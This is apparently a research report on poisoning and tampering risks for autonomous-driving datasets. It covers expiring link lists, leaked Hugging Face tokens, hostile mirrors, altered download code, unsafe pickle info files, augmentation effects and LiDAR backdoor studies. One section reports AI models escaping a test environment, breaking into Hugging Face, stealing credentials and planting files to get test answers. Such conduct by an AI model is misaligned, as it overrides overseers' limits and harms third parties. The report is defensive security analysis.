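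The share of a dataset that one stolen account could affect depends on how many uploaders the dataset has. In OpenDV's YouTube footage, the average uploader supplied about 50 videos, or 2.3% of the total. That is over two hundred times the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could buy for $60. CROWD's uploads come from roughly 5,000 channels, so the average channel supplies about 0.02%, although a few are very large.

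An attacker would gain more from controlling the list itself than from controlling any account. The list is a small text file of video identifiers, and changing one identifier replaces a whole video with any other on YouTube, including one the attacker filmed. Like KITTI, OpenDV and CROWD each depend on one publisher's files.

| | Image lists such as LAION-400M | YouTube driving lists such as OpenDV | Archives such as KITTI |
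|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher releases | Web addresses and captions | Video identifiers and labels | Pictures, scans and labels |
| Outsider's way in | Buy expired domains | Take over an uploader's account | None through single samples |
| Possible change | Replace pictures | Cut or delete footage | Not applicable |
| Share exposed | 0.01% for $60 | About 2.3% per average uploader | Nothing |
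| Exposed if the publisher's own files change | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Researchers have so far mostly measured how much data goes missing. When Alam and colleagues asked YouTube for details of the videos in CROWD, they got nothing back for 2,762 of them (3.3%), probably because the uploaders had removed them or made them private. They warn that the footage a user can rebuild may shrink or change after release. No one seems to have published a count of the listed videos that uploaders have trimmed, or a test of a driving model trained on a tampered list.

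Common ways of handling dead links can make matters worse. *Theia* (2026) describes a rebuild of Incidents1M, an image dataset outside driving that also consists of links. Many links were dead, and some downloads were error pages saved under an image's file name. The download program discards such files and replaces each failed link with another from the 1.7 million that remain, until the dataset reaches its planned size. Two people who run the program a year apart could therefore end up with different pictures. The program also checks only that each file arrived whole, a check an attacker's picture would pass.

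Some driving models do train on web footage of this kind. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a video model trained first on OpenDV and then on nuScenes and nuPlan. *ReSim* (2025) describes a driving-scene simulator that got most of the variety in its training data from OpenDV. *Orbis 2* (2026) describes a model that predicts driving video. The parts of that model that compress images into a compact code were trained on 2.6 million frames from a mix of datasets that included OpenDV, BDD100K and nuScenes. Anyone tracing which datasets might have affected it would have to check both the archives and the links.

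### What has happened outside experiments

When Carlini and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported a real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, so they looked for one. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain. It belonged to a reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. People who downloaded the dataset after that got the advertisement paired with unrelated captions, though the reseller presumably wasn't trying to affect any model.

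LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, so Carlini and colleagues compared numerical summaries of the images instead. By April 2022, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains were serving at least one changed picture. They examined a few thousand domains, about one in a thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. If an attacker had changed only a few pictures on each domain, those domains would not have been among the 700. The result makes a large, crude attack before mid-2022 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

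The best-documented harm from a link list was accidental. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the much larger successor to LAION-400M, contained links to suspected images of child abuse. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* puts the number at 1,673. LAION took the dataset offline at once and asked users to delete their copies. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking it with child-protection organisations that keep lists of known images and addresses. It had removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion links, or about 0.00004%.

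As far as anyone knows, nobody placed those images on the web to influence a model. An automated crawl collected them along with everything else. Developers had already trained models on the data before the clean-up. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, stayed easy to download until the week of the re-release, eight months after LAION withdrew the data.

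If a driving lab learned that its copy of a dataset was poisoned, deleting the files wouldn't change the models it had already trained on them, or the models other people had built from those.

Re-LAION-5B is still a list of links, so its domains continue to expire. It includes a digest for each image, and users who check their downloads against these digests are safe from swapped pictures. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a recaptioned subset of Re-LAION-5B. Anyone who downloads that subset's images from their original addresses has the same exposure as users of the full list.

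LAION changed its method for its newer video dataset, LAION-BVD, and gives users copies of the videos from its own storage if it approves their access request. It started from 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube and two similar sites, and reports that it downloaded about 80 million of the videos. Changes that uploaders made after the download don't affect these copies, but users depend on LAION's storage the way KITTI's users depend on KITTI's.

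## Tampering with an official copy or a mirror

Because the four driving datasets come as whole archives, an attacker has to replace the hosted files, direct people to different files, or change the download program.

| Way in | What the attacker needs | Whose downloads change | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | One working key or token | Everyone who downloads after the swap | A recent date on an old file |
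| Breach of the hosting platform | Control of the host's own systems | Potentially every dataset on the platform | Probably nothing until the host announces it |
| Abandoned address | Registration of a lapsed name | People who follow old links or run old code | A dead link that works again |
| Look-alike repository | A free account and a believable name | People who pick the wrong copy | An unfamiliar uploader |
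| Hostile owner | The access they already have | Everyone who downloads after the change | An update without an explanation |
| Altered download code | A way into the program's release process | Everyone who installs that version | A package that differs from its public source code |

### Stolen credentials

A storage service lets anyone with the right password, key or token (a long string that a program sends in place of a password) replace a file. A thief who has one of these can replace the file without breaking into the service.

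Truffle Security, which sells a scanner for leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face for them. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Many, such as logins for small databases and keys for sending email, are unrelated to hosting data. People had left them in code or text that somebody later collected. In one case, someone pasted code containing an Amazon key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public dataset of chats. Mirrors then spread about 18 copies of the key.

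The most relevant credentials are 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation's account. Someone with a write token can do whatever its owner can do to a repository, such as deleting lines from a label file or uploading a new archive under the old name, and the repository's history would attribute the change to the owner. An administrator's token would presumably allow the same changes to everything the organisation publishes. The most-downloaded BDD100K mirror had about 400 downloads a day in June 2026, so a tampered copy there would spread quickly. Ayrey withheld the owners' names, and outsiders can't tell whether any of these tokens controls a copy of a driving dataset.

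The scan also found 3,343 working Amazon keys, 907 of which could list storage buckets. KITTI and nuScenes both publish from Amazon buckets. But permission to list a bucket's contents doesn't include permission to overwrite them, and Ayrey doesn't count the keys that could overwrite anything.

Truffle Security benefits when companies worry about leaked keys, and its headline number is much larger than the number relevant to datasets. Some of the credentials also give access to very little. For example, the typical exposed MongoDB database held 2.8 MB, and many had names that suggested a tutorial or side project. Still, the count of working tokens is hard to inflate because a login attempt shows whether each one works. The company shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and has added its scanner to Hugging Face's automated checks.

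Users would have little evidence that a file had been swapped. A swap should be easier to notice in KITTI than in most datasets, because Amazon's registry lists KITTI as "Not updated", so a recent date on one of its archives would be unusual. But publishers sometimes re-upload old files for innocent reasons, so a recent date is only a reason to ask them about it.

### A breach of the hosting platform

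In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's dataset-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to other internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to the police.

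The attack used the malicious dataset to run code and did not require anyone to train a model on it, so it was not data poisoning.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing how well they could exploit security flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a model built only for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report of the same day, the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines.

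After the intrusion, Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users run on the site). It was more definite about the software it publishes itself, which it had "verified clean". Hugging Face can compare that software with the digests it expects. They matched, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze of the technical report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Datasets come from outsiders, often without any independent record of what the files should be, so the company presumably had to rely more on its logs to check them.

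Those logs offer limited reassurance. noze reports that the intruder read the database behind the dataset service but never wrote to it, and that Hugging Face found its public datasets unaffected. The intruder did gain write access to the company's source code, but reviewers found no unauthorised changes there. OpenAI later reported one draft change to a private repository. Nobody merged it and its branch no longer exists, so the two accounts agree if the reviewers were describing only what remained.

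The models did write to public dataset repositories, though. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, the models used public dataset repositories to store and pass on stolen data, including a private benchmark. Neither company has reported a changed image or label in an existing dataset, but the episode shows that exposed write tokens are useful in practice. It also supports Ayrey's findings with evidence from a company that doesn't sell a scanner.

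OpenAI's models also tampered with something much like a mirror. OpenAI kept an internal store of outside software so that its test machines could install packages without going to the internet. The models got the store to keep their own files under the name of a trusted benchmark's software, and the next machine to request that software could have received those files instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A university's shared copy of nuScenes could fail in the same way, since a student loads the dataset by name and gets whatever files are on the shared disk.

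Techzine reported that in an earlier breach of Hugging Face, someone gained access to some of the secrets stored for Spaces, and that the company revoked several tokens in response. People who download from a platform can't detect such a breach themselves. In July, several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals, but according to noze, nobody connected them while the attack was running.

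### Abandoned addresses and look-alike repositories

Storage addresses can lapse, as the domains behind LAION-400M did. Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) links to a warning that attackers can reuse abandoned Amazon storage buckets in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through a supplier they trust.

Programs are more vulnerable than people here, because a person may be suspicious when a link that was dead last month works again. The script in Ultralytics' *KITTI Depth Dataset* contains the fixed address of KITTI's bucket, which is in use and under its owners' control. If they ever move the files, it would be safest to keep the old bucket name and leave the bucket empty, since installed copies of programs like this one will keep requesting it for years.

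A look-alike repository doesn't change anyone else's files, so the real publisher has no tampering in its own files to detect. It can also easily pass for an honest mirror, because some honest mirrors of driving datasets come with little information about their origins.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a tool for detecting malicious models, which found four real pieces of malware on Hugging Face. One of them opened a connection that let its operator control the victim's computer, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report. The tool could detect all four because they contained code that ran when a user loaded the model. It would have nothing to detect in a copy of KITTI with 200 pedestrians missing, because that copy contains no code.

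Altered nuScenes data is already openly available on Hugging Face, where one researcher offers a set of attacked laser scans for testing how detectors cope. The description states that every scan contains an attack and directs users to nuScenes for clean ones. Each file set is a few gigabytes, and some are named for the width of the wedge, from 10 to 60 degrees, in which the attack removes something from the scene. The warning is in the description but not in the scans, and mirrors of driving data have lost their descriptions before. Someone who copied the files without the page would have poisoned nuScenes frames without the warning.

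### Owners who turn hostile

The person who uploaded a mirror can change it at any time, and so can anyone who later takes over the account. Users have no reason to suspect a change, because the copy has been good for years.

This has happened with software. In November 2024, PyPI, the index from which most programmers install Python packages, investigated a report about a package called aiocpa and found that the package's own maintainer was adding disguised code that sent users' credentials to a chat account. No outsider had to steal access, and to users it looked like an ordinary update from the usual maintainer.

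Readers can compare two versions of code line by line, but driving datasets consist almost entirely of binary and other opaque files, which neither people nor tools can easily review. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), written after a different attack, advised projects to refuse such files, including archives, from contributors for this reason. KITTI's label files are readable text, but most people receive them inside an archive of thousands.

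The copy's owner may also change it without malice, for example by correcting what they think are wrong labels or replacing the files with a smaller version to save space. Whether or not the change is malicious, the user sees an unexplained update.

### Altered download code

The best-documented case involving a tool for driving data is the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics' Python package, which Vumetric says had almost 60 million downloads at the time. Between 4 and 7 December, an attacker got four malicious versions (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46) onto PyPI.

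The attacker published the first two versions by compromising the automated process that Ultralytics used to build and release the package, and the other two by using an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. PyPI's own systems were not at fault. Investigators could trace how the last two were published because they lacked the provenance records that the normal process produces and had no matching activity in the project's source code.

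The malicious code changed the function the package uses to download files. According to *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), by the security company Snyk, the altered function downloaded a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on victims' computers. It didn't change anyone's training data. These versions also couldn't have downloaded the KITTI copy that Ultralytics now offers for object detection, because Ultralytics added it in version 8.3.225, long after the attack.

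The malicious versions were available for about 22 hours. The cryptocurrency mining made the attack easier to notice. Within three hours of the first release, someone reported that Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, had blocked their account for mining. Others found their processors running at full load. Almost nine hours after the release, a user reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code on GitHub. Ultralytics then released another version, 8.3.42, which was also infected and stayed up for an hour.

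An attacker could have used the same access to poison data with less chance of being noticed. Code that deleted every tenth cyclist's label after a download would use no noticeable computing power, so Google would have had no reason to block anyone. The mismatch between the PyPI package and GitHub would still have revealed the tampering, and a warning might have come within a day. But removing the package from PyPI wouldn't repair the datasets it had already changed on people's disks. Checking the official archives would not have revealed the damage, because they would have been intact.

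Since then, Ultralytics has added more driving data to its tools. Besides the converted KITTI copy, it offers Argoverse-HD, a set of labelled road images that its software downloads and converts on first use. The depth script, for models that estimate how far away each pixel is, downloads about 190 GB of archives from KITTI's bucket, converts them and deletes the originals.

Neither the depth script nor the configuration for the converted KITTI copy includes a digest for the software to check. Deleting the archives saves a lot of space, but it leaves anyone who later suspects a bad download without the files to compare with another copy.

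An earlier version of the depth script mistakenly put 72 of the 652 test frames into the training set. Ultralytics recently fixed the script, but it downloads the data only when the test images are missing, so people who already had a copy keep the faulty split until they delete the folder themselves. They would keep a poisoned archive in the same way, however quickly KITTI's maintainers restored the clean file.

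### Known cases involving driving data

As of 5 December 2026, no public report appears to document deliberate tampering with KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, BDD100K or their mirrors. The event that comes closest to raising concern is the restoration of KITTI's server in September 2026, but there is no evidence that an attack caused it.

This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. People complain when an attacker steals their passwords or mines cryptocurrency on their machines, but the victim of a poisoned dataset gets a model that misses some pedestrians. Models trained on clean data do that too, so the victim may not suspect tampering.

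Errors in another driving dataset suggest that people can overlook a lot. Udacity, an online school, published labelled road images that thousands of students used to learn about self-driving cars. In 2020, staff at Roboflow, a computer vision tools company, checked 15,000 of the images by hand. Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* reports that they found problems with 4,986 of them, or 33%. Thousands of vehicles and hundreds of pedestrians had no labels.

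There is no sign that anyone left the labels out on purpose, but the result looks just like wrong-label poisoning, at a far higher rate than an attacker would need to risk. The missing labels came to public attention only after a company checked the images one at a time. A fault on that scale would be unlikely to last in the official copies of KITTI and nuScenes, which have had much more scrutiny than Udacity's data. It could last longer in a mirror with a few dozen downloads a month, which doesn't get that scrutiny.

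Dwyer (2020), in *A popular self-driving car dataset is missing labels for hundreds of pedestrians*, asked users of public datasets to check their integrity before relying on them. Roboflow also corrected the labels and re-released the dataset in several formats, as the licence allowed. The new version is probably much better, but anyone who trains on it relies on Roboflow's labels as well as Udacity's images.

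## Tampering through subsets, conversions and added labels

Many people who train on KITTI never open its original label files. They load a version converted to another format, or they pair the official images and scans with a label file from a research group's code repository. Both are derived datasets, as are small subsets and new labels for the same recordings. An attacker who alters a derived dataset needs no access to the publisher's servers, and the publisher's own files stay unchanged.

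### Subsets and conversions

Tiny subsets are the least worrying targets for tampering. MMDetection3D's *Dataset Preparation*, the data guide for an open-source toolkit that trains 3D detectors, offers Waymo-mini, which has two training segments and one validation segment. It is meant for debugging code, and nobody would put a model trained on so little data in a car. MLCommons' *3D Object Detection using BEVFormer (tiny)* describes an industry benchmark whose command automatically downloads preprocessed nuScenes validation data. Altering that data would distort a score but wouldn't affect the training of any model.

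Conversions matter more because people train on them, and each one changes more than the file format. Ultralytics puts 5,985 of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images in its training set and the other 1,496 in its validation set. TensorFlow uses 6,347 for training, 423 for validation and 711 for testing. MMDetection3D has users download lists of frames from another project's GitHub account, with a command option that turns off the check on the server's identity. Someone who intercepted the connection could supply lists that leave out chosen frames or move validation frames into the training set, though they couldn't change labels that way. Users can drop that option and, because the lists are short text files, easily compare them with another copy.

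Ultralytics also removes KITTI's "don't care" regions, a change it discloses in its documentation. Training then penalises a model for correctly detecting an unlabelled distant car, just as it would if someone had deleted the car's label.

Some conversions are made from other conversions. LanceDB made its KITTI dataset from the Parquet version on Hugging Face, so any fault in the Parquet labels would probably be in LanceDB's version too. LanceDB stores the images as lossy JPEGs, while KITTI published lossless PNGs, so a user can't compare the two sets pixel for pixel. Hugging Face marks each of the 26 Parquet files "Safe", but its scans check for threats such as malware and don't test whether the bounding boxes are in the right place.

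A conversion fault can also keep affecting people after it is fixed. Ultralytics has corrected the KITTI depth script that put test frames into the training set, but it discloses in its documentation that it trained its released depth models on the faulty split. People who download those models are affected even if they never use the dataset.

### Annotation files shared by code repositories

nuScenes' own labels come in several linked tables. Training code needs everything about a frame in one place, so most toolkits gather it once and save it as an "info" file in pickle, Python's format for storing objects. MMDetection3D's *NuScenes Dataset* guide lists the contents. Each frame's record has the paths of the laser scan and the six camera images, the matrices that relate the sensors to one another, and a list of objects. Each object has seven numbers for its 3D box, a class, a velocity and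 a count of the laser points inside the box.

In the toolkit's example settings, the training software reads labels from the info file and opens the original dataset only for images and scans. If someone changed a box in the info file, a user could verify every official archive and still train on the changed box. The camera matrices also need checking, because an error in one would misplace every object in that camera's view without changing any 3D box.

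Research groups share these files to save other people time. MMDetection3D provides ready-made ones for KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Rebuilding the files for PF-Track, an object-tracking model, takes about three hours, according to its guide *Preprocessing nuScenes*. OpenDriveLab offers both ready-made files and a script for its driving model UniAD, and warns that people who generate their own files must also edit a path in the settings. The UniAD guide includes only a download link for another pickle file, which contains "motion anchors", typical future paths from which the model starts its predictions. None of these guides lists digests for the files.

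Two untampered info files for the same dataset can also differ. SimMOD, a camera-based detector, prepares its data slightly differently from MMDetection3D, so users may need to regenerate the files. MMDetection3D changed its own layout in version 1.1.0 and supplies a script to update older files. There is therefore no single correct file to compare with. One Hugging Face user uploaded a 696 MB info file for the nuScenes training set, and the site recorded its SHA-256 digest. The digest identifies that upload but does not show how the user made the file.

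Loading a pickle file can also run malicious code, a risk that opening a KITTI text file doesn't carry. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and some of those instructions can make Python import a function and call it. Someone who tampers with an info file can therefore make it run a program when a user loads it, before training starts and with that user's access. Python's documentation warns people to unpickle only data they trust.

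The risk of malicious code is easier to deal with than false labels. An info file in MMDetection3D's current layout needs little beyond lists, dictionaries, text and numbers, so a loader that rejected everything else would block most such attacks. Research groups could also publish the same records as JSON, a text format that can't run code, though the files would be larger and slower to load.

### Labels that other people have added

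Waymo keeps a public list of datasets that other groups have built on its recordings. It names the makers of each dataset and, for half of the datasets, says something about how they produced the labels.

| Dataset | Maker and year | What it adds | How the labels were made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSkelMo | University of Glasgow, 2025 | Pedestrians' body movements, over 14,000 seconds | Automatically, then compared with a small number of human-verified labels |
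| OmniNOCS | Google Research, 2024 | Object outlines, coordinates and 3D boxes | No method given |
| WOMD-Reasoning | University of California, Berkeley, 2024 | About 3 million questions and answers | Automatically |
| ROAD-Waymo | Oxford Brookes University, 2023 | Actions and locations of road users | No method given |
| Causal Agents | Google Brain and Waymo, 2022 | Which road users affected the driver's behaviour | No method given |
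| Scene Flow | Google Brain and Waymo, 2021 | The motion of each laser point | Calculated from the tracked boxes |

Waymo warns that the automatic labels in 3DSkelMo have not been comprehensively checked by humans, and says a later release of WOMD-Reasoning may have human verification and better accuracy. Waymo's own collection of 1.2 million views of vehicles and pedestrians also includes automatic pixel-by-pixel labels.

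Derived labels also keep the faults of the version they came from. Google Brain and Waymo calculated the Scene Flow labels from version 1.2 of the Perception dataset, so a misplaced box in that version gives a wrong motion to every laser point inside it. If Waymo later corrects the box, the Scene Flow labels stay wrong until someone recalculates them. The Causal Agents release includes deliberately altered copies of the Motion validation data, for testing how well models cope with the changes. Someone could mistake these copies for the originals, as with the attacked nuScenes scans on Hugging Face.

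Question-and-answer labels are harder to check than boxes. An attacker could change the answer to "Is the cyclist about to cross?" from yes to no, and counting laser points would not expose the change. Changing 0.01% of WOMD-Reasoning would alter about 300 of its 3 million answers. Some of its questions concern the map or the motion of vehicles, so a program could recompute those answers from Waymo's own data. Others concern road users' intentions, and a person has to watch the scene to check those answers. DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes, comes with a subset of the nuScenes images on three hosts, so anyone who downloads the images there relies on a mirror as well as on new labels.

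When a model writes the labels, poison in its own training data could in principle affect them. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tests a similar risk in language models that learn from text written by other models. Ordinary poisoning mostly failed to carry over, because the questions used to generate the text rarely touched the poisoned topic or contained the trigger. An attack designed to spread did carry over, by hiding the poison inside harmless samples so that the model might reproduce it when answering unrelated questions.

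### A pedestrian moved by a converter

Take the invented pedestrian from the first section, who stands 15 metres ahead of the car, in a picture 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high. A YOLO label has five numbers for each object: its class, then the centre, width and height of its rectangle as fractions of the picture. An honest converter would write this line, in which 3 is Ultralytics' number for a pedestrian:

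`3 0.60709 0.56053 0.02738 0.22453`

A dishonest converter adds 0.05 to the second number:

`3 0.65709 0.56053 0.02738 0.22453`

The rectangle moves 62 pixels to the right. The pedestrian is 34 pixels wide, so the rectangle now misses them and marks whatever is beside them. The shift is about 1.3 metres at that distance, since 84 pixels of height correspond to 1.75 metres. Suppose the converter also deletes one pedestrian's label line in each of nine other frames and leaves every image unchanged.

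KITTI's maintainers couldn't detect the tampering, because nothing on their server has changed. A user who compared the images with the official ones would find that they all match. The label files would differ from KITTI's, but so would those from an honest YOLO conversion. The validation score wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because ten frames out of 7,481 barely affect it and the validation labels come from the same converter. Someone who looked through 100 random frames would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing any of the ten, and might mistake a missing box for an annotator's error.

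Anyone with KITTI's official labels, a download of a few megabytes, could find all ten changes in minutes. They would multiply the fractions by the image's width and height and compare the results with KITTI's pixel values. The moved pedestrian's centre is 816 pixels from the left edge in the converted file and 754 in KITTI's labels. Rounding to five decimals alone would shift it by less than a hundredth of a pixel. Comparing the number of objects in each frame, excluding "don't care" regions, would reveal the nine deletions.

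The comparison works only if the converter has documented its rules. If it also left out very small or heavily hidden objects without documenting this, the user would find thousands of differences and struggle to pick out the ten that matter.

Richer formats make some changes easier to find without the official labels. LanceDB's version keeps KITTI's 3D boxes as well as the 2D rectangles, in eight parallel lists with each object at the same position in every list. If someone moved only the rectangle, a user could project the 3D box into the picture with KITTI's calibration data and see that the two no longer match. If someone deleted an entry from one list but not the others, the later objects would get each other's sizes and positions. But an attacker who removed the pedestrian from all eight lists and corrected the object count would leave a consistent record. The laser-point counts in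 the nuScenes info files can also reveal tampering, because a box moved 1.3 metres will usually contain a different number of points from the recorded count, but an attacker could recount the points and update the record.

### Does augmentation clean poisoned data?

Most people who train a detector also augment their data, which means making extra or varied training samples from existing ones, for example by flipping an image or rotating a scan. Some researchers also train a generative model to produce new samples. Augmentation defends against poisoning with no extra work if it dilutes the altered samples, but it makes the poisoning worse if the generator copies the alterations.

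Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested poisoning with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained a classifier to tell apart two classes of computer-designed 3D shapes from ModelNet, with 1,500 training shapes and 300 test shapes per class. To poison a shape, they deleted half its points at random but kept its correct label (clean-label poisoning). They poisoned only training shapes from one of the two classes, and repeated every experiment five times.

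In one version of the experiment, the classifier learned from the original shapes, including the altered ones. In the other, a GAN learned from those shapes first, and the classifier then learned from the GAN's output for the attacked class. The training sets were the same size in both. They defined the attack success rate as

(*FN*_after − *FN*_before) / *N* × 100,

where *FN* is the number of test shapes of the attacked class that the classifier missed, before and after poisoning, and *N* is the total number of test shapes.

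| Poisoning rate | Attack success without GAN | Attack success with GAN | Modelled impact without GAN | Modelled impact with GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% | none given | 9% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 4% | 13% |

The formula understates the attack's effect because *N* includes all 600 test shapes, but only 300 belong to the attacked class, so the rate can never exceed 50%. The 17.6% rate with the GAN means about 106 extra misses, or 35% of the attacked class, and the 5.8% rate without it means about 35, or 12%. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.93 without the GAN and 0.79 with it.

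Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation amplified the poison. The gap in their experiment is large and consistent, but it depends on what they mean by augmentation. The GAN's shapes appear to replace the originals of the attacked class, whereas generated samples are normally added to the real ones. The 40% poisoning rate is also very high, with at least 600 altered shapes, or 1,200 if they counted the rate over the whole training set. The shapes are single objects with no road around them, and a real scan of a distant car often has far fewer than half as many points. They write that extending the test is difficult because few suitable datasets exist, but nuScenes alone has 40,000 labelled frames with laser scans.

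The last two columns of the table come from a model of how a fault spreads through a vehicle. It links assets (sensors, training data and control unit) to functions such as pedestrian detection, and those functions to processes such as decision making. The model takes the attack success rate as input and calculates the probability that decision making would suffer. The strengths of the links between assets come from nuScenes, but those between functions and processes were set by hand. Multiplying each attack success rate by 0.74 and rounding reproduces all five impact figures. The model therefore adds very little to the classifier results, and "13%" shouldn't be read as the chance that a car makes a bad decision.

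The evidence that augmentation sanitises data comes mostly from photographs. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on every training image of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures. With no defence, the model assigned patched pictures of another class to the poisoned class 100% of the time. CutMix, which pastes a random rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion, reduced this to 36%, probably because the rectangles often cut through the patch. It also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 85% to 94%. Mixup, which blends two whole pictures, left the attack at 100%, since the patch stays visible in the blend.

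The defences worked less well against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes faint changes to many pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs with ordinary flips and crops, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. When the attacker prepared the poison with the same augmentation in mind, the success rate against mixup rose to 72%. The strongest defence blanks out parts of each picture in several ways and trains on the hardest version. It cut the attack's success rate to 5%, or 20% against a prepared attacker, but lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 86%. The paper's title describes the defences as having no accuracy tradeoff, which is true only of the weaker ones.

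Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, ran an experiment closer to the GAN one and got both results. They stamped a trigger on pictures of other things, labelled them as garbage trucks, and trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on a dataset that included them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 73.4% of the "garbage truck" pictures it generated had the trigger, so the generator amplified the trigger. But a classifier trained on generated pictures was much harder to attack than one trained on the poisoned originals. Attack success, the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier took for garbage trucks, fell from 87.1% to 0.65% at a 1% poisoning rate, and from 99.4% to 55.6% at 5%.

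At low poisoning rates, most of the generated pictures with a trigger actually showed a garbage truck. The generator had in effect corrected the false labels, so the classifier was less likely to rely on the trigger. This protection faded as the poisoning rate rose, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.5 to 5 points. On a second image collection, with a different trigger, attack success at a 1% poisoning rate fell only from 83% to 48%.

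The two generator experiments probably gave different results because the attacks were different. Pan and colleagues' poison depended on wrong labels, which a generator can undo by drawing the right object. Lazrag and colleagues' poison had correct labels but damaged shapes, so the GAN had no mismatch to correct and learned to make damaged shapes. A clean-label attack on driving scans would be more like Lazrag and colleagues' attack.

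In tests on laser-like data, simpler augmentation often failed to stop backdoor attacks. *PointBA* (2021) reports that random jitter and scaling lowered the success of its backdoors on 3D shapes by at most 5 percentage points. Rotation lowered the success of two of the attacks by less than 10 points. It stopped the attack that uses a rotation as its trigger only when the augmentation and the trigger both turned the shape about the vertical axis. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) likewise reports that six kinds of augmentation barely affected a backdoor whose trigger is a conspicuous extra object, while the rotation attack was vulnerable. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* that rotation and the removal of stray points weaken earlier attacks, but their own attack, which bends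 the shape slightly, kept a success rate above 80% in most tests.

*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) demonstrates three ways to insert a backdoor through augmentation code, the functions that transform training data. A user who had verified every image and label would still be exposed to these attacks. The paper recommends inspecting any augmentation code obtained from others.

The standard augmentation for driving scans is mild. MMDetection3D's typical settings for laser-based detectors on nuScenes rotate each scan by up to 22.5 degrees, scale it by up to 5% and mirror half of the scans. These are close to the transformations that *PointBA*'s backdoors mostly survived, and none resembles CutMix. The toolkit can also cut labelled objects out of training scans and paste them into others. If an attacker had moved an object's bounding box, the cut-out would contain the wrong points, and training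 could reuse it in many scenes. Nobody seems to have measured how far this would spread a poisoned label.

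## What a poisoned copy does to a driving model

Several research groups have trained driving models on altered copies of KITTI and nuScenes and measured how the models behave. These groups worked with whole road scenes, whereas Lazrag and colleagues poisoned single computer-designed shapes. The groups assume an attacker who can change the training data but can't control the training, much like someone who runs a mirror of a dataset.

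### Cars that a laser-based detector stops reporting

In the earliest of these studies on laser scans, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues considered a developer who collects training data from public datasets and car owners, one of whom is malicious. The attacker can't see the rest of the data but knows which type of detector the developer uses. The researchers justified assuming this knowledge by pointing to open-source driving software and possible leaks by employees.

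They took 3,187 clean KITTI scans and added poisoned ones until these made up 14% of the training set, which is about 520 scans. In each poisoned scan they placed a cluster of extra points, imitating an ordinary object, on the roofs of two-thirds of the cars, and deleted those cars' boxes. The detector learned to treat a car with such an object on its roof as empty road. Their attack success rate is

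(triggered cars that the poisoned model misses) / (all triggered cars) × 100,

measured on 100 validation frames with the trigger on every car. The largest object gave a rate of 92%. On clean scans, the share of objects that the model found fell by 7 percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model. A poisoning rate of 2% still gave more than 50% success, and 6% gave more than 70%.

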